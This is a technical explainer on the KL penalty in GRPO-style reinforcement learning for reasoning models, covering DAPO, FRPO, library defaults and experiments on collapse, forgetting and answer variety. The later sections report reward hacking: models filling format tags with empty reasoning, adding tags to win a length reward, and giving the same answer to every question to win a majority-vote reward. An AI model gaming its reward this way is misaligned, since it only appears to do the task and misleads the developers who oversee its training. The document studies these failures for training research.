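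They explain the problem by looking at what normalisation makes GRPO maximise. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO on average maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the probability of a correct answer. The slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1−p)), the inverse of the rewards' standard deviation. Normalisation should multiply only the reward by this slope, which it can't do once the reward and penalty are combined.

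Their method, FRPO, therefore normalises the rewards first and subtracts the penalty afterwards:

advantage of token t = GRPO advantage − β Σ_{s≥t} log-ratio_s.

This includes the effect of each token on later ones and treats k1 as a constant. PPO's ratio then multiplies the whole advantage, so it also corrects the penalty for old samples at the token level. The method needs about ten more lines of code than GRPO and no extra passes through the models.

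The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks of pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts:

| Model | No penalty | k3 in loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO did much better than the usual penalty on the largest model and slightly better on the smallest. On the 4-billion-parameter model it did worse overall, scoring about 5 and 9 points lower on the two competition benchmarks, AIME 2024 and 2025. These are pass@16 scores, which favour models that produce varied answers, so they are a poor measure of accuracy on a single attempt. The correct gradient can work with GRPO if the penalty comes after normalisation, but its benefit isn't consistent across model sizes.

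Some software has moved away from k3 in the loss. According to Liu and colleagues, the OpenRLHF library has added k2 as a loss, and ProRL, a method for long reinforcement-learning runs, combines this loss with regular resets of the reference policy. Shah and colleagues report that the Prime-RL library appears to have removed its KL loss. But Yao and colleagues still describe k3 in the loss as the common choice in GRPO implementations.

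## Why did DAPO remove the penalty?

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, dropped the KL penalty from GRPO because they considered it unnecessary for a model that learns to reason at length. Their model, trained from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B, scored 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model after twice as many training steps. But Yu and colleagues did not test removing the penalty by itself, so the score is little evidence for or against it.

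### The stated reason

According to Yu and colleagues, the goal of RLHF is to change a model's behaviour without taking it too far from where it began. But when a model learns to write long chains of reasoning, "the model distribution can diverge significantly from the initial model", so they conclude that restricting this divergence is unnecessary.

The policy's move far from the starting model doesn't by itself justify removing the KL penalty, because the penalty only matters for a policy that would otherwise move far. The move also has to be useful and cause no problems. The paper provides some evidence for both. The starting model scored near 0% on AIME and almost never went back to check its own steps, which the trained model does. The reward is a rule (+1 for an answer equivalent to the correct one, −1 otherwise), which Yu and colleagues chose because policies exploit reward models.

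In theory, though, a large gain in accuracy doesn't require moving far from the original model. Suppose that model solves a problem 1% of the time. A policy that solves it half the time, but keeps the model's relative probabilities among correct answers and among incorrect ones, has a reverse KL of only 1.6 nats. If the model solved the problem once in a million attempts, the KL would be 6.2 nats. Even at *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the penalty would then be 0.25, against a gain of 0.5 in accuracy. In practice, training doesn't find this nearest policy because it also changes the style and length of every answer, which increases the KL. So the case for removing the penalty depends more on how training reaches a good policy than on how far away good policies are.

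The behaviour may not be entirely new either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several pretrained models on 500 mathematics questions and found that nearly all of them, including the one behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, already produced some self-reflection before any reinforcement learning.

### The limits that remain

In the notation used for GRPO, DAPO maximises

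(1 / Σ_i |y_i|) Σ_i Σ_t min(ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) A_i),

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, and each group must contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. There is no reference policy in the formula. The name stands for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization, after two of its four changes to GRPO.

"Decoupled clip" means that the upper and lower clip ranges differ, with ε_low at 0.2 and ε_high at 0.28. In early runs with the usual 0.2 on both sides, the policy's entropy fell quickly and the answers within some groups became nearly identical. Yu and colleagues blame the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach 1 in one round of sampling and updating, while a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. Increasing ε_high lets the probability of unlikely tokens rise more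 in each round. They kept ε_low at 0.2 because a larger value would let training push the probability of some tokens to zero.

Like PPO's original clipping, DAPO's wider range doesn't replace a KL penalty, because it doesn't limit the total distance from the starting model. The higher ceiling only lets a token's probability rise faster, from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 rounds instead of 22.

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards every question whose 16 sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Without a KL penalty, these questions would contribute nothing to the update because the reward has no effect on them. In GRPO, the penalty still pulls the model towards the reference model on these questions. Dynamic sampling would remove that pull if it were combined with a penalty.

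The third change gives every token in the group the same weight. Under GRPO's average, a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. Yu and colleagues found that very long answers often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO's averaging penalised too weakly. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep text coherent, whereas DAPO relies on the reward and the weighting of tokens.

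DAPO's last change is a length penalty. It is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then grows steadily to −1 at the maximum length of 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1.

### What the ablation measured

Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. One change, "overlong filtering", omits from the loss any answer that hits the length limit.

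| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + higher upper clip range | 38 |
| + length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (DAPO) | 50 |

No row in DAPO's results table isolates the effect of removing the KL penalty, and DAPO doesn't state whether its GRPO baseline included one. If the baseline had no penalty, the whole 20-point gain came from the other changes. Otherwise, the table mixes the effect of removing the penalty with the effects of other changes. The comparison with DeepSeek's 47% doesn't isolate the effect either, because the two runs also differ in data, clipping and much else.

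### Does a checkable reward make the penalty pointless?

Liu, Chen and colleagues give a more precise reason than DAPO does for removing the penalty. Their method, Dr. GRPO, removes GRPO's division by answer length and by the standard deviation of rewards. They argue that a rule that checks the answer is equally accurate however much the policy changes, so the penalty is no longer needed to keep the policy within the range where a reward model is accurate. They set β to zero throughout, so they did not compare training with and without the penalty.

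The argument covers only one of the penalty's purposes, and it depends on the rule being reliable. Developers have put considerable work into making the rule reliable. Yu and colleagues rewrote the answers to their training problems as integers, which a program can compare without parsing mistakes. For example, a problem whose answer was 11 − 2√6 now asks for the answer in the form k − m√n and then for k + m + n, which is 19. The French developer Mistral cut about 700,000 mathematics problems to 38,000 for its first reasoning model, partly by removing proofs, multi-part questions and problems with doubtful answers.

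A rule-based reward can still accept wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for an idealised form of training, that a KL penalty limits how much the probability of exploiting such errors can change. That protection is weak at the penalty coefficients (β) used to train reasoning models. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalised objective allows a KL of up to 1/β, which is 1,000 nats at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's β of 0.001. An exploit can go from appearing in one in a million answers to appearing in every answer with a KL of only about 14 nats.

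An accurate check does not prevent overfitting either. In DAPO's runs, the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems.

Another result from Liu, Chen and colleagues strengthens the case for removing the penalty, although they use it to make a different point. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks with different prompt templates, the fixed text placed around each question. The model averaged 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with Qwen's own and 0.0% with DeepSeek-R1's. A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model under the same prompt, so with DeepSeek's template it would have pulled the policy towards a reference that answered almost nothing correctly.

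### Two opposite complaints

Mistral dropped the penalty for nearly the opposite reason to DAPO's, though the two sound similar. According to *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, the policy in GRPO "diverges substantially regardless" of the penalty, so keeping a reference model isn't justified. If that is right, removing the penalty changes little. DAPO implies that the penalty holds back a policy that needs to move away from the reference model, in which case removing it should improve results.

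Both can be true at different penalty strengths. Mistral's observation is what we would expect from the gradient of k3 at a small β, since the weight on a token never exceeds 1, however unlikely the token is under the reference model. But a penalty at β = 0.5 clearly held models back in the experiments by Liu, Liu and colleagues described earlier.

*Magistral* otherwise follows DAPO closely, weighting tokens equally and discarding uniform groups. Mistral adjusted the upper clip range between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable. In preliminary experiments, the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian in its answers. A KL penalty might have discouraged this if the starting model rarely did it, but Mistral targeted the mixing directly. It translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, reasoning and answer were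 all in the same language. Mixing then became rare.

### Direct tests

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the most influential direct test in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO, a value function and a reward of 1 or 0. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared a KL term in the loss, a KL penalty in the reward, and neither. Training with neither gave the longest answers and the best average score over MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). They also reported that both forms of the penalty slowed training. Leaving out the KL loss also gave better results in a second comparison, on a Llama 3.1 model that had already had supervised fine-tuning.

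A penalty in the reward favours shorter answers, so the effect on length is expected. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the paper shows these results as curves and its text gives neither final scores nor the coefficients. With a badly chosen β, a penalty would give worse results than no penalty, even if a well-chosen β would have helped.

Open-Reasoner-Zero also shows that training can be stable with little explicit restraint on the policy. The policy was updated exactly once on each batch of samples, so the ratio ρ was 1 at that update and PPO's clipping never applied. There was no KL term either, so only the learning rate of 10^−6 and the length of training limited how far the policy moved. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024.

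It didn't lose general knowledge, either. Its MMLU score rose from 83.3 to 84.9, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version, rose from 55.1 to 74.4. Some of the second gain probably reflects better use of the answer format, but a model that had forgotten much of what it knew would not score this well. Mistral similarly found that training on text alone preserved or improved its model's ability to interpret images, follow instructions and call functions. These results are reassuring about forgetting, although neither run was compared with an otherwise identical one that used a penalty.

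One explanation is that reinforcement learning on fresh samples tends to stay near the starting model even without a penalty. Lambert cites Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that, among the policies that solve a new task, this kind of training favours those closest in KL to the original. He also shows a public GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL from the initial model rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control.

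On a smaller scale, *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compared three training methods with and without the penalty on Qwen3-1.7B. Ordinary GRPO without the penalty raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.5% to 54.0%. The paper calls the difference from the penalised runs "relatively small". Together with the results of Liu, Liu and colleagues at β = 0.5, these tests make it likely that a strong penalty hurts mathematical reasoning and that a weak one often makes little difference. They don't establish that removing the penalty is always harmless. In the FRPO experiments in the previous section, at least one model did much better with the usual k3 penalty than with no penalty.

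### What a reference model costs

GRPO had already removed PPO's value function, and DAPO replaces the reward model with a rule that checks answers. Removing the KL penalty also removes the reference model, so the policy is the only model used in training.

A frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, most of the memory of one large GPU. The policy takes several times as much, because training also stores gradients and the optimiser's running averages. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a whole PPO system training Llama 2 models. The scoring stage in the table includes both the reference model's and the reward model's passes over the responses, so its figure overstates the time the reference model takes.

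| Model size | GPUs for the reference | Scoring stage | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 of 16 | 33 s | 471 s |
| 13 billion | 4 of 32 | 30 s | 609 s |
| 34 billion | 4 of 32 | 326 s | 1,526 s |
| 70 billion | 4 of 32 | 323 s | 4,489 s |

The reference model takes an eighth of the GPUs at every size, and at most 5% to 7% of the time in three of the four runs. Its share of the time should be even smaller for reasoning models, since writing a long answer token by token takes far longer than scoring it in one pass. Developers can also move the reference model to ordinary memory when it is idle. The documentation of verl, the open training library Yu and colleagues used to build DAPO, recommends this for models above 7 billion parameters, although it slows training somewhat.

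So the saving is modest, and it is a good reason to drop the penalty only if the penalty isn't helping.

### Library defaults

Many developers use their training library's default KL coefficient, which varies between libraries. In version 0.22.1 (2025) of TRL, a widely used library, the default for GRPO is zero. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says several studies have shown that the KL term isn't essential for GRPO, and cites *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and *DAPO*. The default may well be sensible, but the three citations support it less than they appear to, because only *Open-Reasoner-Zero* tested removing the term, and it did so with PPO.

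Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* also gives zero as the default, in which case the library loads no reference model. verl's *Config Explanation* (version 0.5, also 2025) lists the KL loss as off by default, but a comment there recommends turning it on for GRPO. EasyDeL, a smaller library, keeps *DeepSeekMath*'s value. Lambert gives a fixed 0.05 for open-instruct, the code behind *Tulu 3*.

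| Library | KL coefficient | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | 0 | GRPO default |
| Unsloth | 0 | GRPO default |
| verl | 0.001, with k3 | GRPO, once the user turns the KL loss on |
| OpenRLHF | 0.01 | PPO example script from 2024 |
| EasyDeL | 0.04 | GRPO default |
| open-instruct | 0.05 | Default, in the loss |

Two papers that both report "GRPO with default settings" may therefore have used different training objectives. Hugging Face also publishes a DeepSeek-R1-style recipe that sets β to 0.001, so the advice varies even within one library.

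### Practice since DAPO

Not everyone removed the penalty. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) appeared in the same month as *DAPO* and applied GRPO directly to a range of pretrained models, but it kept the KL penalty. By 2026, several prominent open-weight developers had dropped it. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 report removes the term to speed up improvement during reinforcement learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy.

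Lambert was also involved in TMax, a 2026 recipe for training models to work in a computer terminal. In the team's tests, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0. Instability grew when tasks took more than ten turns and was absent when they took fewer than five. Lambert attributes such failures to drift between the policy being trained and the one that generated the samples, which a comparison with the reference model does not measure. Long tasks make this drift worse because the policy changes while they are still running, and because the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software.

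Newer methods therefore refine the limit that DAPO kept. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (2026) ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two policies, and it measures the difference by subtraction, where PPO uses a ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the ratio is 2, far outside PPO's clip range, although the policy has barely changed. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is 1,500 times as large, but its ratio of 1.19 is within the range. DAPO raised the upper end of the clip range as an earlier correction for the same imbalance.

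This all comes from developers who publish their training recipes, and closed laboratories may do things differently. OpenAI's account of its o1 reasoning model, for example, left out the key details of training, which is partly why Yu and colleagues wrote *DAPO*.

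## When does a penalty still help in training for reasoning?

A KL penalty can still help a reasoning model when training would otherwise collapse, or when the model has to keep abilities that the training task doesn't use. Experiments support both benefits, although some used very small models or measured distance from a recent snapshot of the policy instead of the starting model. Weaker evidence suggests that a penalty keeps answers varied or stops a policy from exploiting its reward.

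### Preventing collapse

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liao, Xie et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts video, on more than 100,000 questions about indoor scenes, such as how many chairs a room contains or how far apart two objects are. Training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, but a coefficient of just 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With that coefficient, the 2-billion-parameter model's average score on a benchmark of similar questions rose from 23.3 to 35.4.

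The evidence of collapse is a plot of the format reward, which the model earns by putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. The plot comes from a different setup than the score of 35.4, because the model with that score answered directly and had no format reward. Liao and colleagues also say the need for a penalty may be specific to this kind of problem.

The effect of such a small coefficient is surprising, since a gain of one standard deviation in reward would offset 10,000 nats of KL. One possible reason is that the penalty helps the policy recover if it starts to produce text that fails every check. Every advantage is then zero, and only the pull towards the reference can still move the policy. Optimisers such as Adam divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient can produce a step of ordinary size. The study did not test this explanation.

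Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, measured the effect of the penalty more carefully, but on a toy problem. He trained two-layer transformers from scratch to reverse sequences made of two symbols. The model earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each prompt. The table shows the share of sequences with any mistake after training, from runs with 20 random seeds:

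| Sequence length | GRPO with penalty (β = 0.04) | GRPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

This penalty measures distance from the old policy, which generated the batch, because a model trained from scratch has no earlier version worth preserving. Kaddour made several passes over each batch, and the penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from the data. At the first update on a batch, the policy still equals the old policy, so the penalty has no gradient and takes effect only from the second update. It would therefore do nothing in a run like Open-Reasoner-Zero, which makes exactly one update per batch. Kaddour's result supports limiting drift within a batch, which is also the purpose of PPO's clipping, but it is little evidence on whether a reasoning model needs a fixed reference.

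Using each batch only once may be an alternative to the penalty. In a further test with sequences of eight symbols and 32 attempts per prompt, GRPO's error was 4.3% with one pass over each batch and 6.3% with four. The penalty has little or no effect with one pass. But the number of passes had an erratic effect, as two passes gave an error of 37.6%.

The same test showed that groups with equal rewards can be useful. At the start of training, about 90% of groups contained no correct attempt. Their advantages are zero, but when Kaddour left them out of the loss, the error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. He thinks the penalty on these groups pulls the policy back towards the old one after other groups have moved it. DAPO discards such groups, so a developer who adds this kind of penalty to it might do better to keep them.

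Shah and colleagues found that a penalty with a suitable gradient also stabilised their asynchronous runs, which train on older samples. To shorten answers, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts the reward according to the number of reasoning tokens. If the policy changes too fast, it can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason, so the paper uses a penalty to slow the change. The penalty's reference is a copy of the policy, refreshed at regular intervals.

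### Long runs and a moving reference

A fixed reference can limit how much a model improves over a long run. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has exp(1/β) times the reference's odds of answering correctly. At β = 0.5, a model that starts with 1% of its answers correct should stop improving at 7%. If the developer then makes the improved policy the new reference, the next optimum is 36%, and two more resets raise it to 80% and 97%.

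The coefficients used for reasoning are much smaller. At β = 0.001, the theoretical limit on accuracy is too close to 100% to explain why progress would stall. A more likely cause is that the penalty's share of the update grows during training. As the model improves, more groups contain only correct answers and contribute no advantage, but the penalty still applies to every token and discourages changes in style and length that are unrelated to correctness. Resetting the reference model to the current policy brings the penalty back to zero, so the reward can move the policy again.

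NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps with a KL penalty, periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already trained successfully over a long run with its reference replaced every 400 steps. Both runs also changed many other things, so they don't show how much replacing the reference helped.

Zhang and colleagues, who corrected the importance weights in GRPO's penalty, also move the reference. They replace it after a set number of updates, or when a moving average of the KL per token passes a target. They wanted to limit how far the policy moves in each stretch of training without tying it to the initial checkpoint. Ziegler and colleagues' controller also had a target KL, but it responded to a high KL by raising β, which pulled the policy back. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a high KL moves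 the reference forward and removes the pull, so the target doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total.

Using the previous iteration's model as the reference also saves memory, because the training program can store that model's probabilities for the sampled answers and keep only one model on the GPU. Dropping the reference model, as DAPO does, then saves little additional memory.

Zhang and colleagues adopted DAPO's clip range, length penalty and way of filtering questions, so DAPO is a closer comparison for their methods than GRPO. At the best checkpoint, DAPO scored 57.4% on AIME 2024, and four versions of their method scored 52.6%, 57.8%, 59.6% and 61.8%. The two highest scores came from versions that penalise the forward KL. Training with a moving penalty can thus produce results like DAPO's, but any advantage over DAPO is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems and one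 version scored lower.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that repeatedly resetting the reference worked better in RLHF than lowering β. One baseline kept the original reference and lowered the coefficient to β/i in the i-th stretch of training. If every stretch reached its optimum, this schedule would produce the same series of policies as the resets. In the experiments it did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model has just proved reliable, whereas a weaker penalty lets it leave that region in any direction.

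This explanation applies less to reasoning, because a rule that checks answers has no such region. The experiment does show that the path of training matters when training stops before reaching the optimum. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 1,500 total training steps, resetting less often gave a better trade-off between the gold score and the KL. Resetting too early moves the reference to a policy that has not yet moved far from the old one.

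### Keeping abilities outside the training task

A reset also removes the pull towards the starting model, and with it any protection for that model's other abilities. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that this protection can help. The paper used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that accepts images, on 20,000 questions. Without a penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher at most points in training on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, but its score later began to fall while the penalised model's kept rising. The penalised model also did consistently better on general tests of image understanding, and its scores varied less during training.

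Hong and colleagues attribute the late decline to forgetting. Their remedy weakens the penalty only where it seems to do most harm, on correct answers to hard questions. For a correct answer in a group where a share d of the answers is wrong, the coefficient becomes

β × (1 − e^(e(d−1))).

If four of the eight answers are wrong, a correct answer gets 74% of the usual penalty, and if seven are wrong, it gets 29%. Incorrect answers keep the full penalty. Standard GRPO already has a similar effect, because dividing rewards by their standard deviation weakens the penalty relative to the reward on hard questions.

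| | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| GRPO without penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with constant penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 |
| GRPO with difficulty-dependent penalty | 66.1 | 40.1 |

The constant penalty lowered the MathVista score by 3.6 points, while the difficulty-dependent penalty raised it above the score without a penalty. These seem to be peak scores, because 66.1 is also the peak that the paper gives for the run without a penalty. If so, the table leaves out that run's late decline and makes training without a penalty look better than it was.

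The exact shape of the formula matters less than the table might suggest. A linear version, which multiplied the penalty by 1 − d, peaked at 63.5, and a cubic version peaked at 64.6. Differences of a point or two on one benchmark could be noise. The study also didn't compare these versions with a smaller constant β, which is the simplest way to weaken the penalty.

The final model, whose training also discouraged long wrong answers, improved on both general benchmarks, from 54.1 to 61.3 on MMStar and from 47.6 to 48.9 on MMMU. Some of the improvement came from new learning, because the training data included general questions about images.

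A penalty may be redundant as a guard against forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which Lambert reports, links forgetting to how far a model drifts from its starting point, so a penalty that limits drift should also limit forgetting. But the paper also finds that reinforcement learning on fresh samples tends to stay close to the starting model anyway.

Reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model because it raises the probability of correct answers the model already produces. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time. If training raised that to 100% and kept the relative probabilities of the correct answers, the reverse KL would be log 100, or 4.6 nats. Supervised training on a correct solution written by someone else has no such tendency. If the starting model would write that text once in 10^20 attempts, a policy that always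 writes it has a reverse KL of 46 nats, ten times as much, even though both policies always answer correctly.

The correlation between distance and forgetting also doesn't show whether a penalty that reduces the distance on the training prompts will reduce forgetting. For InstructGPT, mixing in pretraining text limited forgetting better than a much stronger penalty did.

So *RL's Razor* is better evidence for training on fresh samples than for a penalty. Open-Reasoner-Zero and Magistral kept their general abilities without a penalty, but Hong and colleagues' result shows that this isn't guaranteed, at least for a small model that learns from images. A developer can start without a penalty, test the model on general benchmarks during training, and add a penalty if the scores fall.

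### Variety among correct answers

Many researchers expect a KL penalty to preserve variety, because it discourages the policy from abandoning answers that the reference gives. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the objective often has an optimum with little variety, even if training works perfectly. For two answers, the closed form of the optimum gives

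log [π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β.

A small β magnifies the effect of any difference in reward. At β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10^43 times as likely as another that was equally probable under the reference model. Bonuses of that size, such as Magistral's 0.1 for answering in the language of the question, are common in training for reasoning. With a weak penalty, a minor bonus can therefore determine which kind of correct answer the model continues to produce.

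Suppose a question has a common solution, which the reference writes 30% of the time, and a rare one, which it writes 2% of the time. The remaining 68% of its answers are wrong. The common solution earns 0.9, the rare one 1.0 and a wrong answer nothing. The table gives the optimal policy under each kind of penalty:

| β | Reverse KL: common | Reverse KL: rare | Reverse KL: wrong | Forward KL: common | Forward KL: rare | Forward KL: wrong |
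|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 15% | 0.02% | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.07% | 99.9% | 0% | 3% | 96% | 0.7% |

Under the reverse KL, the two solutions are equally likely only at β = 0.1 / log 15, or about 0.037. The common solution is more likely above that value, and the rare one is more likely below it. This value differs from question to question, so no single β can keep the solutions to every question varied.

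GRPO's accidental forward KL does not guarantee variety. Forward KL is known for preserving variety because it spreads a simple distribution over every peak of a complicated target. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this reputation comes from distributions too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve. A language model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks under either divergence, so variety depends on whether the target has several peaks. In the table, forward KL concentrates probability more gently, but it still puts 96% on one solution at β = 0.01.

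With a plain right-or-wrong reward, both solutions earn 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference's 15 to 1 ratio of common to rare at every β, under either kind of KL. As β falls, wrong answers disappear and the policy approaches 94% common and 6% rare.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which seems to contradict GX-Chen and colleagues. The two papers use the same formula for the optimum but define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training* proves that every answer with a probability above zero under the reference keeps one, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all good answers are likely. At β = 0.01, the common solution in the table still has a probability above zero, but a user would see it less than once in a thousand answers.

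A penalty can still be better for variety than no penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that the KL term opposes it. The example shows this if each of the three kinds of answer has its own adjustable score, both solutions earn a reward of 1, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward with no penalty. The update to each solution's score is then proportional to that solution's current probability, so the common solution's score grows faster. By the time 99% of answers are correct, the common solution is about 200 times as likely as the rare one, whereas at the penalised optimum it is 15 times as likely.

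This may partly explain why a corrected penalty raised the largest model's pass@16 from 64.6 to 72.6 in Yao and colleagues' experiments, since varied attempts improve that score. But reverse KL only weakly penalises the loss of a rare solution. In the example, a policy that always gives the common solution has a KL of 1.20 nats, compared with 1.14 for one that keeps both solutions in their original ratio. A policy can therefore have a low KL from the reference and still have lost a rare but useful method.

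Changing the reward addresses variety more directly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A KL penalty then only has to keep the policy near the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual objective but raise the rewards of good answers that the reference considers unlikely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer z with the highest reference probability and gives every other good answer y the reward

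r(z) + β log [π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

In the example at β = 0.01, MARA leaves the common solution's reward at 0.9 and gives the rare one 0.927 instead of 1.0, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. Subtracting the usual KL penalty from this reward cancels π_ref(y) and leaves a constant minus β log π(y). MARA therefore replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus among good answers, but keeps the pull towards the reference for bad ones.

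GX-Chen and colleagues report better and more varied output from both language models and molecule-generating models. The adjustment is small for short answers. For long chains of reasoning, however, the log-probabilities of two correct answers can differ by thousands of nats, so the adjustment could exceed the reward for being correct even at β = 0.001.

### Loopholes in the reward

A very small penalty doesn't stop a policy from exploiting its reward. In Liao and colleagues' runs, some answers earned the format reward with empty reasoning tags. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model earned it by adding more tags.

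GRPO averages its KL penalty over tokens, which can also make the penalty too small to prevent reward hacking. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, where the reward is agreement with the most common answer in the group. A policy can earn the full reward by giving the same final answer to every question, which requires changing only a few tokens. Suppose an output has 1,000 tokens and the policy changes the distribution of the last five by 4 nats each. The mean KL is then 0.02 nats, and at β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.0008, while advantages are typically around 1.

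The paper's remedy is to exclude the answer tokens from both the reward and penalty terms of the loss. The policy can then make its answers agree only by changing its reasoning. The paper proves that if this changes a fixed fraction of the reasoning tokens by at least some minimum amount, the KL penalty grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning. It concludes that the policy will have to improve its reasoning instead.

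The proof doesn't fully support that conclusion. It sums the penalty over tokens, while standard GRPO averages it, and the average doesn't grow with length. If every reasoning token changed by 0.5 nats, the averaged penalty at β = 0.04 would be 0.02, still far below a typical advantage. The policy also may not need to change much of its reasoning. It could reason normally and then write a short last sentence that gives the same answer every time, just before the tokens that the method leaves out.
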